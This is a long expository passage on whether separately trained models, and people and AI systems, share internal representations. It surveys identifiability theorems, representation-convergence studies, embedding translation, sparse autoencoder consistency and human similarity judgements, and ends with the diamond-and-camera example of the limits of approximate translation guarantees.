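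Joint training also makes the agents represent each value of the shared factor with the same output. Suppose the shared factor is one number, and contrastive learning makes the outputs fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly. Only two smooth, invertible functions do this, one that increases with the shared factor and one that decreases. Encoders trained together always learn the same function, since otherwise their outputs would not match. A second training run on the same data may produce the other function. If it does, when an encoder from the first run outputs 0.9, an encoder from the second will output 0.1 for the same value of the shared factor, even though both have recovered the factor perfectly.

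With two or more shared numbers, infinitely many functions spread their outputs evenly over the square or cube, so flipping the scale usually would not make two runs match. The theorems guarantee that an invertible translation between the runs exists, but finding it requires more paired examples or other information about how the outputs correspond.

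## Do separately trained models arrive at the same latents?

The encoders in the previous section were trained together on matched pairs. Language models from different companies are trained separately, and their training text may differ. If two such models still make the same predictions, how closely must their internal quantities agree?

### Models that make identical predictions

A language model turns a text x into a list of M numbers, f(x), called its embedding. It also has a list of M numbers, g(y), for each possible next token y, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability it gives to y is

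p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. The dot means that the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Many image classifiers have the same form, with class labels in place of tokens.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models always make the same predictions, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map. To see why, compare the probabilities of two tokens, a and b. The sum cancels, which leaves

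log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)).

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. M pairs of tokens give M such equations, and solving them gives one model's embedding as a linear function of the other's. This works if the M differences g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent, which takes at least M + 1 tokens. Language models usually have more than enough. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, many times the length of its embeddings.

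The theorem covers only the last layer, where the embedding is little more than the predictions in another form. It also doesn't show that individual latents match across models, because a linear map can mix them, as in the earlier example of a speaker's age and pitch.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to embeddings of different lengths and drops the requirement of M independent directions. Suppose a model's embeddings have three entries, but the token vectors differ only in the first two. The third entry never affects a prediction, so another model could distort it in any way or leave it out. Marconato and colleagues prove that the parts of the two models' embeddings that do affect predictions are still related by an invertible linear map.

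Some properties therefore hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, a linear function of one model's embedding of a text may give the model's answer to "Is the text written in English?" If that function uses only the parts of the embedding that affect predictions, every model with the same predictions has an equivalent function. The proof requires the models to share a vocabulary of tokens. Marconato and colleagues expect a version of the result to hold for partly overlapping vocabularies but have not proved it.

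### Models that make nearly identical predictions

Separately trained models never agree exactly, a problem that also limits the theorem about Alice's and Bob's natural latents. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) proves that two models can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence even when no linear map brings their embeddings close together.

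In their construction, the label vectors all have the same length and point outwards from a centre, like the hours on a clock. The embedding of each input points roughly towards its correct label. The second model arranges the labels in a different order around the circle and moves the input embeddings with them. "Dog" might lie between "cat" and "horse" in one model and between "ship" and "truck" in the other. An invertible linear map can rotate, stretch or reflect the circle, but it cannot change which labels are next to each other.

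Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more confident in the correct label, so their predictions converge even though their embeddings don't change. The table shows this for simulated models. The mean canonical correlation is 1 when the embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map.

| Length of label vectors | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
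| 3 | 0.887 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.037 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The models still disagree about the unlikely labels, but these labels barely affect the divergence. If one model gives a label a probability of one in 10,000 and the other gives it one in 100 million, the difference adds only about 0.001 bits to the divergence. But the embeddings depend on the logarithms of the probabilities, which differ here by more than 13 bits.

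Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two classifiers trained on the same set of small photographs. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one classifier, but between cars and horses in the other. The classifiers performed about equally well, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because their predictions were not nearly identical, with a divergence of about 1.1. The embeddings also had only two entries, which forces ten classes into some order around a circle. Larger embeddings leave more room for every class to be near all the classes it resembles.

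The 2025 paper recovers a guarantee by measuring the distance between predictions differently. Its distance is based on how much the difference between the models' rescaled log-probabilities varies across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each embedding. For embeddings with 1,000 entries, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.0005. For the two photograph classifiers, it is informative only below 0.25, and their distance was about 1.55. In simulations, wider networks learned closer predictions and more similar representations, even at distances where the bound is uninformative.

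Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. A model's logits are the scores f(x) · g(y) before it turns them into probabilities, shifted to average zero over the labels. The logit distance d is the root-mean-square difference between two models' lists of logits. For embeddings of length M, the mean canonical correlation is at least

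1 − d² / (Mμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's logits in the weakest of the M directions in which they vary.

A small Kullback–Leibler divergence also implies a small logit distance if both models give every label a probability of at least some τ. But d² can be as large as 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

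The 2026 paper also tests what this means for concepts that people recognise. The researchers trained a teacher network on artificial pictures of birds to predict the species and an attribute, such as the colour of the crest. They then trained students to imitate only the teacher's species predictions, and checked whether a linear function of each student's embedding could still identify the attribute. Guessing would be right 3 per cent of the time.

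| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on Kullback–Leibler divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on differences in logits | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

The first student names the birds slightly better than its teacher but has lost nearly all of the teacher's linear information about attributes. It also has a larger Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher than the second student, so some of the gap may come from poor optimisation rather than from the difference between the two measures.

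### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The theorems do not settle whether real models converge. In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as models become more capable, their representations approach a common statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

The best-known test by Huh and co-authors used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model represented the pictures and a language model represented the captions. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. The best scores were about 0.16, or one to two shared neighbours out of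 ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They did not settle whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or mostly disagreement.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated representations, and the excess grows with the number of dimensions per example, which is higher in larger models. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so additional layers tend to raise the reported score by chance alone.

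Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeating the whole search. They counted only the part of a score above what shuffled data would typically produce as similarity. One popular score, centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities between all pairs of examples. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which examples are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or even on the distances between neighbours.

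*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while the other scores are global and depend on distances. The researchers built a global score that ignores distances. For each model, they connected all 1,024 examples by the shortest network of links, then counted how many of the 1,023 links two models shared. This overlap also grew with capability, and it ranked the 204 pairs in almost the same order as the neighbour score.

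You and colleagues then gave less credit to a shared link when its length differed between the models. With a mild penalty, the neighbour score kept 86 per cent of its value. With penalties ten and a hundred times as strict, it kept 39 and 6 per cent, and the trend with capability flattened. We would expect roughly these three figures if the lengths of shared links differed by about 17 per cent on average. So when models place the same two examples as neighbours, they also place them roughly the same distance apart, but this match does not clearly improve with capability.

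*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the overlap between vision and language models drops as the collection of examples grows. In a small collection, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog may include any other dogs. In a very large one, they may all be dogs of the same breed in the same pose and light, and a caption rarely mentions all of that. Vision and language models agreed on broad categories almost as much as two models of the same kind do, but agreed less on the finer ordering within a category. Longer captions helped only up to a point. We should expect these results if the picture and the caption have a limited amount in common, however capable the models are.

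Captions are also noisy because two people describe the same scene differently. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats this like measurement error in psychology, where unreliable tests make two abilities look less correlated than they are. If a test's reliability is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 with an exactly measured quantity appears as about 0.57. Correcting for this can change which model looks best. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters aligned better with vision models than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models did. After the correction, it fell behind one family of language models on a set of captioned videos.

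Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank these kinds of agreement by strictness in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The Platonic hypothesis is that models reach the strictest kind, a common representation, but the main evidence for it is the overlap of neighbours, which is near the weak end of the ranking.

None of these scores directly tests what Roeder and colleagues proved. Stretching one axis of a model's embeddings a hundredfold and shrinking the token vectors to match leaves every prediction unchanged. It changes most distances and many neighbours, but the new embedding contains exactly the same information as the old one. Two models can therefore share latents and still have a low overlap. Since identical predictions don't guarantee a high overlap, the overlap that researchers do find needs another explanation, such as similar training.

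### A case where training converges

In 2025 Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang published a proof that deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn, do converge. If such a network computes BAx, then replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the output the same but changes the hidden layer from Ax to GAx. Most of the networks that fit the data perfectly therefore have different hidden layers.

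Ziyin and Chuang proved that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, leads separately trained networks to matching representations in their model. It adjusts a network using a few random examples at a time, and the resulting noise slowly pushes the network towards solutions where the adjustments are small. In their model, two networks of different widths and depths end up with the same representation in every pair of layers, apart from a rotation and an overall scale. This holds even if the networks train on different data, provided that one data set is a linear transformation of the other.

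A rotation preserves distances, so this match is much stronger than identical predictions alone can guarantee. But a deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix can, and none of its layers has to represent anything like the category "dog". Ziyin and Chuang list at least six ways the convergence can fail. The theorem identifies a force in training that may also act on ordinary networks, but it doesn't show that the force is strong enough there to make their representations match.

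### Matching without examples in common

All the comparisons of pictures and captions used pairs that people had matched. Without pairs, two agents can compare only how often each value occurs. *Identifiable Shared Component Analysis of Unpaired Multimodal Mixtures* (Timilsina, Shrestha and Fu, 2024) studies when this is enough. As in canonical correlation analysis, each agent's view is a linear mixture of shared and private factors. The method looks for weights that give the two agents' outputs the same distribution, since it cannot check whether the outputs match on any particular event.

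In the earlier microphone example, each agent could extract its own local noise. If the two noises are unrelated but have the same distribution, the method would wrongly accept them as shared. Timilsina and colleagues therefore require the joint distribution of the shared and private factors to differ between the two views.

Even when both agents extract only the shared factors, their latents may be misaligned. Suppose the two shared factors have a round Gaussian distribution. Rotating this distribution by any angle leaves it unchanged, so one agent's latents could be rotated relative to the other's without any sign of it in their separate distributions. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) gives the general rule for a model that generates data from latents. A transformation of the latents is undetectable exactly when another function the model permits can compensate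 for it and the transformation maps one permitted latent distribution to another.

An asymmetric distribution shows whether a latent's sign has been reversed. Household income, for example, has many values somewhat below the average and a few far above it. If an agent recovered income with its sign reversed, the long tail would be on the wrong side. Timilsina and colleagues prove that the agents' outputs line up if the shared factors are independent and non-Gaussian, no factor has the same distribution as its own mirror image, and no factor's distribution is a rescaled copy of another's. Independent component analysis, a standard method, can then separate the individual factors, up to their order and scale.

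The same reasoning solves the naming problem for two agents who each see a bit and have not agreed on names beforehand, provided that the bit is not fair. If one value occurs 30 per cent of the time for both agents, each can call the rarer value "1". They need enough observations to tell which value is rarer. If the split is 51 to 49, each agent needs about 13,500 observations to identify it with 99 per cent confidence. The same value must also be rarer for both agents. A doctor in a measles outbreak may see mostly positive test results while a doctor elsewhere sees mostly negative ones, so the two might name the results in opposite ways.

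Timilsina and colleagues can drop the conditions on asymmetry if they have as many matched pairs as there are shared dimensions, which is fewer than canonical correlation analysis needs. They tested their method on 1,874 lung cancer cells with two kinds of genetic measurement. Without any pairs, it found the right partner about three times as often as an earlier method that used hundreds of pairs. With a single pair, it did so about five times as often. But they report that matching distributions alone often failed in other applications, probably because real data did not meet the conditions.

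Languages have much richer asymmetries than a skewed curve. In 2023 Goldwasser, Gruber, Kalai and Paradise published a theory of translation without parallel texts, motivated by the communication of whales and other animals. The translator has many messages in the unknown language and knows which messages are plausible in its own, so it can detect a wrong translation rule, which will eventually produce nonsense.

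A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose there are a million candidate rules, and each wrong one turns 1 per cent of messages into nonsense, independently from message to message. After 1,850 messages, the chance that any wrong rule has produced no nonsense is below 1 per cent. Squaring the number of candidates would less than double the number of messages needed. In the two simplified models of language that Goldwasser and co-authors analyse, translation becomes more accurate as the language becomes more complex and as the speakers have more in common. Their results limit the data a translator needs, but not the computation needed to search through the rules. They also depend on wrong rules producing detectable nonsense, which a rule that consistently swapped "left" and "right" might never do.

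### Translating between embedding models

In 2025, Jha and co-authors tested unpaired matching in practice with vec2vec, a method that translates text embeddings from one model into those of another. Its training data is a large collection of embeddings from each model, computed from different texts. A neural network learns to translate between them while a second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. Translating an embedding to the other model and back must also return the original, and similar embeddings must stay similar after translation.

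For the best pairs of models, translated embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. In some tests, the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without a mistake. The embeddings must therefore be arranged very similarly across these models, and irregularly enough that the arrangements fit together in only one way.

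This is much closer agreement than the 0.16 between vision and language models, but the agents have much more in common. All the embeddings came from text, the models were trained on similar material, and the two collections came from the same source. Jha and co-authors emphasise the security risk that someone who steals a database of embeddings can recover information about the documents without access to the model that produced them.

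### Similar geometry and different features

A translation between whole embeddings doesn't pair up individual latents. To find individual latents, researchers need another assumption about which directions in the embedding are meaningful. Kirchner looked for latents in stories with a sparse autoencoder, which relies on the assumption that only a few features are active at once.

In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activity from the same language model, changing only their random initial weights. They then paired the features of different autoencoders as closely as possible. In one test, using autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features had a close counterpart in the other run. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent across runs than the type that keeps a fixed number of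 features active for each input.

Both autoencoders received identical data, so they worked with the same geometry. As agents, they had the same view, method and goal, but most of their features still differed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

When a feature in one autoencoder has no match in another, the second autoencoder may still represent the same information with different features. For example, one might have a single feature for French text where the other has separate features for French news and French poetry. Eisenstat's theorem on condensation guarantees a match only between groups of latents, even when both agents' arrangements are perfect, so comparing features one to one may understate how much two autoencoders share. But a researcher who finds a feature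 for deception in one run cannot assume that the next run will contain the same feature.

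## Do people and AI systems share latents?

Researchers can record a network's internal activity, but they have to infer a person's latents from what the person does. Most use the odd-one-out task, in which an agent sees three objects, such as a robin, a cat and an aeroplane, and picks the one least like the other two.

The most widely used set of pictures, THINGS, covers 1,854 everyday objects. A model that guessed at random would match a person's choice one time in three. People disagree, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts this limit at 67.7 per cent, and concepts drawn from language models fell short of it.

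### Dimensions behind the choices

From millions of choices, researchers can work backwards to a short list of dimensions. Each object has a weight of zero or more on each dimension, and the similarity S of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights. The probability that an agent keeps objects a and b together and rejects c is

exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)).

Suppose the robin has a weight of 2 on "animal" and 1 on "flies", the cat has 2 on "animal", and the aeroplane has 1 on "flies". The similarity is 4 between the robin and the cat, 1 between the robin and the aeroplane, and 0 between the cat and the aeroplane. The agent rejects the aeroplane 94 per cent of the time.

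The method searches for the weights that make the observed choices most likely. Rotating the dimensions would leave every similarity unchanged, so the method also favours weights that are mostly zero and never negative. In practice, this gives similar dimensions each time the method is run.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared 4.7 million human choices with the same number from each of two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. Each set of choices yielded a list of 66 dimensions. Animals, food, electronics and transport appeared in all three lists. White, red, tubular and spherical appeared only in the human list, while vegetables, headwear and livestock appeared only in the models' lists.

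Some of these differences may be small. Du and colleagues suggest that people group vegetables under food. If so, the human concept could still be a function of the models' finer ones. A missing dimension also doesn't mean the agent lacks the concept. ChatGPT-3.5 presumably encoded the fact that snow is white, but colour had little effect on its similarity judgments.

The 66 dimensions predicted new choices by the same agent with 57 per cent accuracy for ChatGPT-3.5 (ceiling 65), 63 per cent for Gemini (ceiling 74) and 64 per cent for people (ceiling 67). Each ceiling is set by the agent's own consistency. These figures measure how well the dimensions summarize each agent's choices, not how well the agents agree. For two other models, Du and colleagues compared the similarities among 48 objects directly with people's. The correlation was 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, which accepts pictures, and 0.51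 for Llama 3.1, which reads only text.

### The same choice for different reasons

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the same approach to VGG-16, an older network trained to classify photographs. They simulated 20 million choices from its internal activity and recovered 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people.

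They first used representational similarity analysis, which lists each agent's similarities between all pairs of objects and correlates the two lists. As *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) explains, this measures whether two systems agree on which things are relatively alike, without fitting anything to the human data. The correlation between VGG-16 and people was 0.55. The human dimensions captured 91 per cent of the variation that could be explained given the noise in people's choices, so noise accounts for little of the gap.

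Mahner and colleagues then paired each human dimension with the network dimension that resembled it most. The best pairs had correlations of up to 0.80, but even these differed on some objects. In one pair that seemed to represent animals, the human dimension was consistently high for animals, whereas the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh.

Two raters judged that most human dimensions reflected meaning, while VGG-16's more often reflected appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks had the same bias, although it was weaker in CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions. In a sizeable fraction of cases, people and VGG-16 made the same choice using different dimensions. For example, a person might reject a hammer shown with a dog and a cat because it isn't an animal, while a network might reject it because it isn't furry.

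A follow-up paper, *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026), describes 162 vision models with 50 dimensions each. Some dimensions recur in many models and others are nearly unique to one. Raters found no visual or conceptual meaning in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted 42 per cent of human choices, and the other half predicted 37 per cent. So the dimensions that models share are also closer to those people use. However, 42 per cent is much nearer to guessing than to the ceiling of about 67 per cent, and the less shared dimensions contributed just as much to the models' own similarities.

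### Coarse and fine distinctions

Agreement also depends on how different the objects are. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) gave 473 people three kinds of odd-one-out question about photographs. Coarse questions showed objects from three categories, fine questions showed three from one category, and boundary questions showed two from one category and one from another. The table gives the range of scores across several vision networks before and after training on human-like judgements.

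| Kind of question | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before training, some networks were as good as people at finding the boundary between two categories, but all of them were poor at judging which of three categories were most alike. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better untrained vision networks, but clearly worse than the trained ones.

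Some models score higher than the agreement among people because the two figures are calculated differently. Five people answered each question. The model's score is how often it matches their majority, while the human figure is how often one person matches the majority of the other four. Suppose 60 per cent of people would choose one picture and the rest would split evenly between the other two. A model that always chose the most popular picture would match the majority of five about 77 per cent of the time, but a person would match the majority of the other four only about 49 per cent of the time. A trained network can therefore score above people without understanding the categories better than they do.

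Other studies report the ceiling as a range. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), the upper figure is each participant's average correlation with the whole group, and the lower figure is the same correlation with that participant left out of the group.

According to the 2024 preprint of the Nature paper, the training began with SigLIP, a network that had learned to match pictures with captions. SigLIP's embeddings predicted 44 per cent of human choices on THINGS. Muttenthaler and colleagues then fitted an affine map to other human choices, which raised the score to 62 per cent. SigLIP therefore already had much of the information behind people's choices, but weighted it differently. The same step raised a standard image classifier's score only from 35 to 45 per cent, although a penalty on large changes may have limited the gain.

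The adjusted SigLIP then answered ten million odd-one-out questions about new photographs, and the other networks learned to imitate its answers. The classifier's score on THINGS rose to 60 per cent. It had placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours and textures, but after training it placed them near other animals.

This is good evidence that networks can learn human similarity judgments from a limited number of examples. It is not evidence that people and networks converge independently, because the training gave the networks the human answers, which counts as a plan in the sense used earlier.

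### Language models, categories and typical members

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated 1,049 items in 34 categories. They sorted each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories and measured the overlap with adjusted mutual information, which averages 0 for unrelated groupings and is 1 for identical ones. The models reached about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which was as good as or better than models a hundred times its size.

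The models did much worse at matching people's judgments of which category members are typical. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues compared such ratings with how close each item's embedding was to the category name's embedding. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The main results don't include a ceiling based on how much people agree with each other, so it is hard to tell how much of either gap comes from noise in the ratings.

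The researchers also scored each grouping by adding the entropy of the cluster labels to the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster, so that lower scores are better. The models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress their concepts more aggressively, while people preserve nuance. But the comparison seems to favour the models, because it measures distances in the model's own embedding and the clustering method chooses groups that keep those distances small. Human categories would probably score worse even if the model's concepts were very similar to people's.

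The typicality result has a similar weakness, because a model could represent typicality without placing typical birds closest to the word "bird". Du and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL's correlation with people was 0.70 when the model was asked to choose the odd one out, but only 0.42 when calculated from distances between its embeddings.

Asking the model also has problems. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that people's concepts had much the same structure whether they listed features, compared three things or rated pairs, while the structure of GPT-3's concepts changed with the task. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' ratings of sentences agreed fairly well with people's, but that models agreed with people much less than people agreed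 with one another on the pattern of similarities between sentences.

Part of the remaining difference may come from what each agent observes. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared text-trained models with people on about 4,400 word concepts and found that they matched well except on features tied to the senses and movement. The training goal matters too. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, vision networks trained to predict a language model's embeddings fitted human similarity judgements better than networks with the same design and training pictures that learned category labels.

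Many of the models in these studies are several generations old. Shani and colleagues had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the method needs access to their embeddings. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the best current systems.

### What a similarity score can hide

A high score over many objects can hide disagreement about a particular concept. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that vision networks represented food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects badly. Suppose 20 of the 1,854 objects in THINGS are royal. About one in 3,000 random sets of three objects would then include exactly two royal ones. If a model never grouped two royal objects, such as a crown and a throne, when people did, its score would fall by at most about 0.03 percentage points.

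A model can also score low and still share a latent with people, as SigLIP's improvement after an affine map shows. A distance is the same in both directions, so no fixed distance fully describes how people judge similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's finding that these judgements depend on context and on the order of comparison.

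A similarity score compares two arrangements of objects. It doesn't test whether either agent's latent is a function of the other's, or whether any latent is a mediator or redundant.

### A two-way test

We can test whether a person's latent is a function of a model's latent, or the reverse. Let L be the person's label for an object, such as "animal" or "not an animal". Let Z be one of the model's latents, divided into a few levels if it is continuous. The person and the model both see the same few thousand objects. On half of the objects, we fit one predictor of L from Z and another of Z from L. On the other half, we record each predictor's average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the correct value.

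Apart from sampling error, these averages can't be lower than H(L | Z) and H(Z | L). A low average therefore shows that one variable is nearly a function of the other, while a high average may only mean that the predictor is bad.

Suppose 20 per cent of the objects are animals. The label then has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The table gives the exact conditional entropies for three possible latents.

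| Model's latent | H(L \| Z) | H(Z \| L) |
|---|---|---|
| High for four-fifths of animals and 5% of other objects | 0.37 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Pet, livestock, wild animal or none of these, with the three kinds of animal equally common | 0 bits | 0.32 bits |
| A constant | 0.72 bits | 0 bits |

In the first row, the label and the latent match on 92 per cent of objects and have a correlation of 0.75, almost as high as the best pairs that Mahner and colleagues found in 2025. Yet knowing either one leaves more than half of the other's entropy unresolved. In the second row, the person's concept is a function of the model's, but the model's concept is finer-grained. The two are the same up to relabelling only if both conditional entropies are zero.

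Prediction has to be tested in both directions. Researchers often train a classifier, called a probe, to predict a human label L from a model's whole embedding Z. This estimates only H(L | Z), which can be close to zero because the embedding contains almost everything about the picture, in which case H(Z | L) would be very large.

The test also needs a human baseline, which we can get by replacing the model's latent with a second person's label. If each person's label leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the other's, we shouldn't expect less uncertainty between a person and a model. The test should include many borderline objects, since a random sample might contain few of the cages and unusual animals on which VGG-16 and people differed.

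Even two low entropies would not show that the latent is natural, because testing that requires at least two views of each thing. The 2026 study by Mahner and colleagues comes close to testing redundancy, because it used 12 photographs of each kind of object. For the most widely shared tenth of dimensions, about 78 per cent of the variation was between kinds of object, so one photograph often gave a fair idea of a dimension's value for the others of the same kind. For the least shared tenth, about 71 per cent of the variation was between photographs of the same kind of object. Mediation would be harder to test, because it requires showing that once the latent is known, one photograph no longer helps to predict anything about another.

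## What do the guarantees allow when concepts are translated between people and AI systems?

Testing concepts one at a time is slow, and a theorem could replace the test wherever its premises hold. Under this theorem, a mediator between two parts of the world determines every variable that can be determined from either part alone.

The guarantees can support translation in either direction. Answering a person's question from an AI system's latents requires the person's concept to be the redundant variable and the AI's latents to be the mediator. Explaining one of the AI's concepts in a person's terms requires the AI's concept to be the redundant variable and the person's latents to be the mediator. The premises are much easier to satisfy when answering a person's question.

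### Equal predictions

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents give the two parts the same probabilities. An AI system that predicts better than the person breaks this assumption, but this often doesn't matter if the person just wants a question answered. The person's concept amounts to a rule for reading each part, such as looking for a diamond in a picture or checking the scale beneath it. The AI can apply both rules inside its own model. If the two readings also match there, the proof works with the AI's probabilities alone, and the person's other errors don't matter.

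The proof fails if the concept is based on a mistake. A medieval physician might have believed that a patient's pulse and urine were both signs of the same imbalance of humours. The two readings don't match in an accurate model, so the AI has no variable to report.

An AI's better predictions cause more problems when it has to explain its own concepts. Suppose it has discovered that two gauges in a factory both respond to a leaking valve, while the engineers believe the gauges are unrelated. A constant is then a valid mediator in the engineers' model, but a constant cannot determine the state of the valve.

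### An agreed division of the world

When two agents divide the same data differently, one agent's latent can leave out something the other's contains, as in the earlier example with four bits. If pictures of a vault taken in the morning and the afternoon both show the same diamond, every mediator between the two times has to include it. But a mediator between the left and right halves of the pictures can leave the diamond out if only one half shows it.

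People tend to divide the world into objects and occasions, while a language model receives tokens and a vision network receives patches of pixels. An AI may also have sensors that the person lacks. The theorem can still apply despite these differences, as long as both agents observe two common parts and those parts are independent given the AI's latents. But it covers only concepts that the common parts reveal. If a concept shows up only in the AI's radar and infrared camera, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a person who relies on visible light has a matching latent.

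### Latents that explain all the dependence

An AI that predicts the second part from the first satisfies this premise almost by construction. Its internal state contains everything about the first part that affects its prediction, so in its own model the two parts are independent given that state. The state therefore determines any human concept that both parts reveal.

Knowing that a concept can be computed from a network's full activity is of limited use, because that activity usually includes the input in some form, and anyone could compute the concept from the input anyway. The theorem also sets no limit on how complicated the function is. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per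 cent accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent from the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers may still determine those concepts in a form that is harder to extract.

People's latents fail this premise. Two photographs of the same room share scratches, stains and wood grain that nobody has names for, so a person's concepts leave much of the dependence between the photographs unexplained. A concept that an AI has and the person lacks therefore need not be a function of any combination of the person's concepts.

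### Concepts that each part reveals

The optimistic case for translation is Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that words should name natural latents. They give reasons to expect very different minds to use the same latents. A system that can pass on only a little information should keep the smallest mediator, and a system that must work when some of its inputs are missing should track whatever is redundant. Both constraints favour the natural latent when one exists. "Temperature" is a good candidate for such a word, and "diamond" may be another.

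The main objection is that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't determine. Suppose one stone in twenty is a glass copy that gives the same camera and scale readings as a diamond. Someone who has seen both readings still has 0.286 bits of uncertainty about whether the stone is real. An AI with access to the sales records might be able to identify the copies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that its latents for the picture and the scale include that information. The person could add a jeweller's test in this case, but for concepts such as pain or good faith, it is much less clear which measurements would be enough.

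### The diamond and the camera

Even when all four premises hold approximately, the translation can fail in the case that matters most. Suppose a diamond is in its vault on half the days and on loan the rest of the time. A camera photographs its pedestal, and a scale weighs whatever is on it. About once in a million days, a thief takes the diamond and puts a perfect picture of it in front of the camera.

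| | Diamond there | Diamond gone |
|---|---|---|
| Camera shows a diamond | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Camera shows an empty pedestal | 0 | 0.499999 |

Let D be "the diamond is there" and C be "the camera shows a diamond". On ordinary days, D and C have the same value. Over all days, knowing C leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about D. Both are natural latents over the picture and the scale reading to within the same tiny error. If the person's concept is D and the AI's latent is C, the approximate theorem guarantees that D is almost a function of C.

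Suppose researchers train a translator to answer "Is the diamond there?" from the AI's internal state. If they train it only on ordinary days, no amount of such data can show whether it has learned D or C.

An exact guarantee would also cover the day of the theft, because it holds in every case that can occur. An approximate guarantee limits only the average error. If the remaining uncertainty is ε bits, the best guess is wrong at most ε/2 of the time, or about once in 100,000 days here. All of those errors could fall on days when somebody has deceived the camera.

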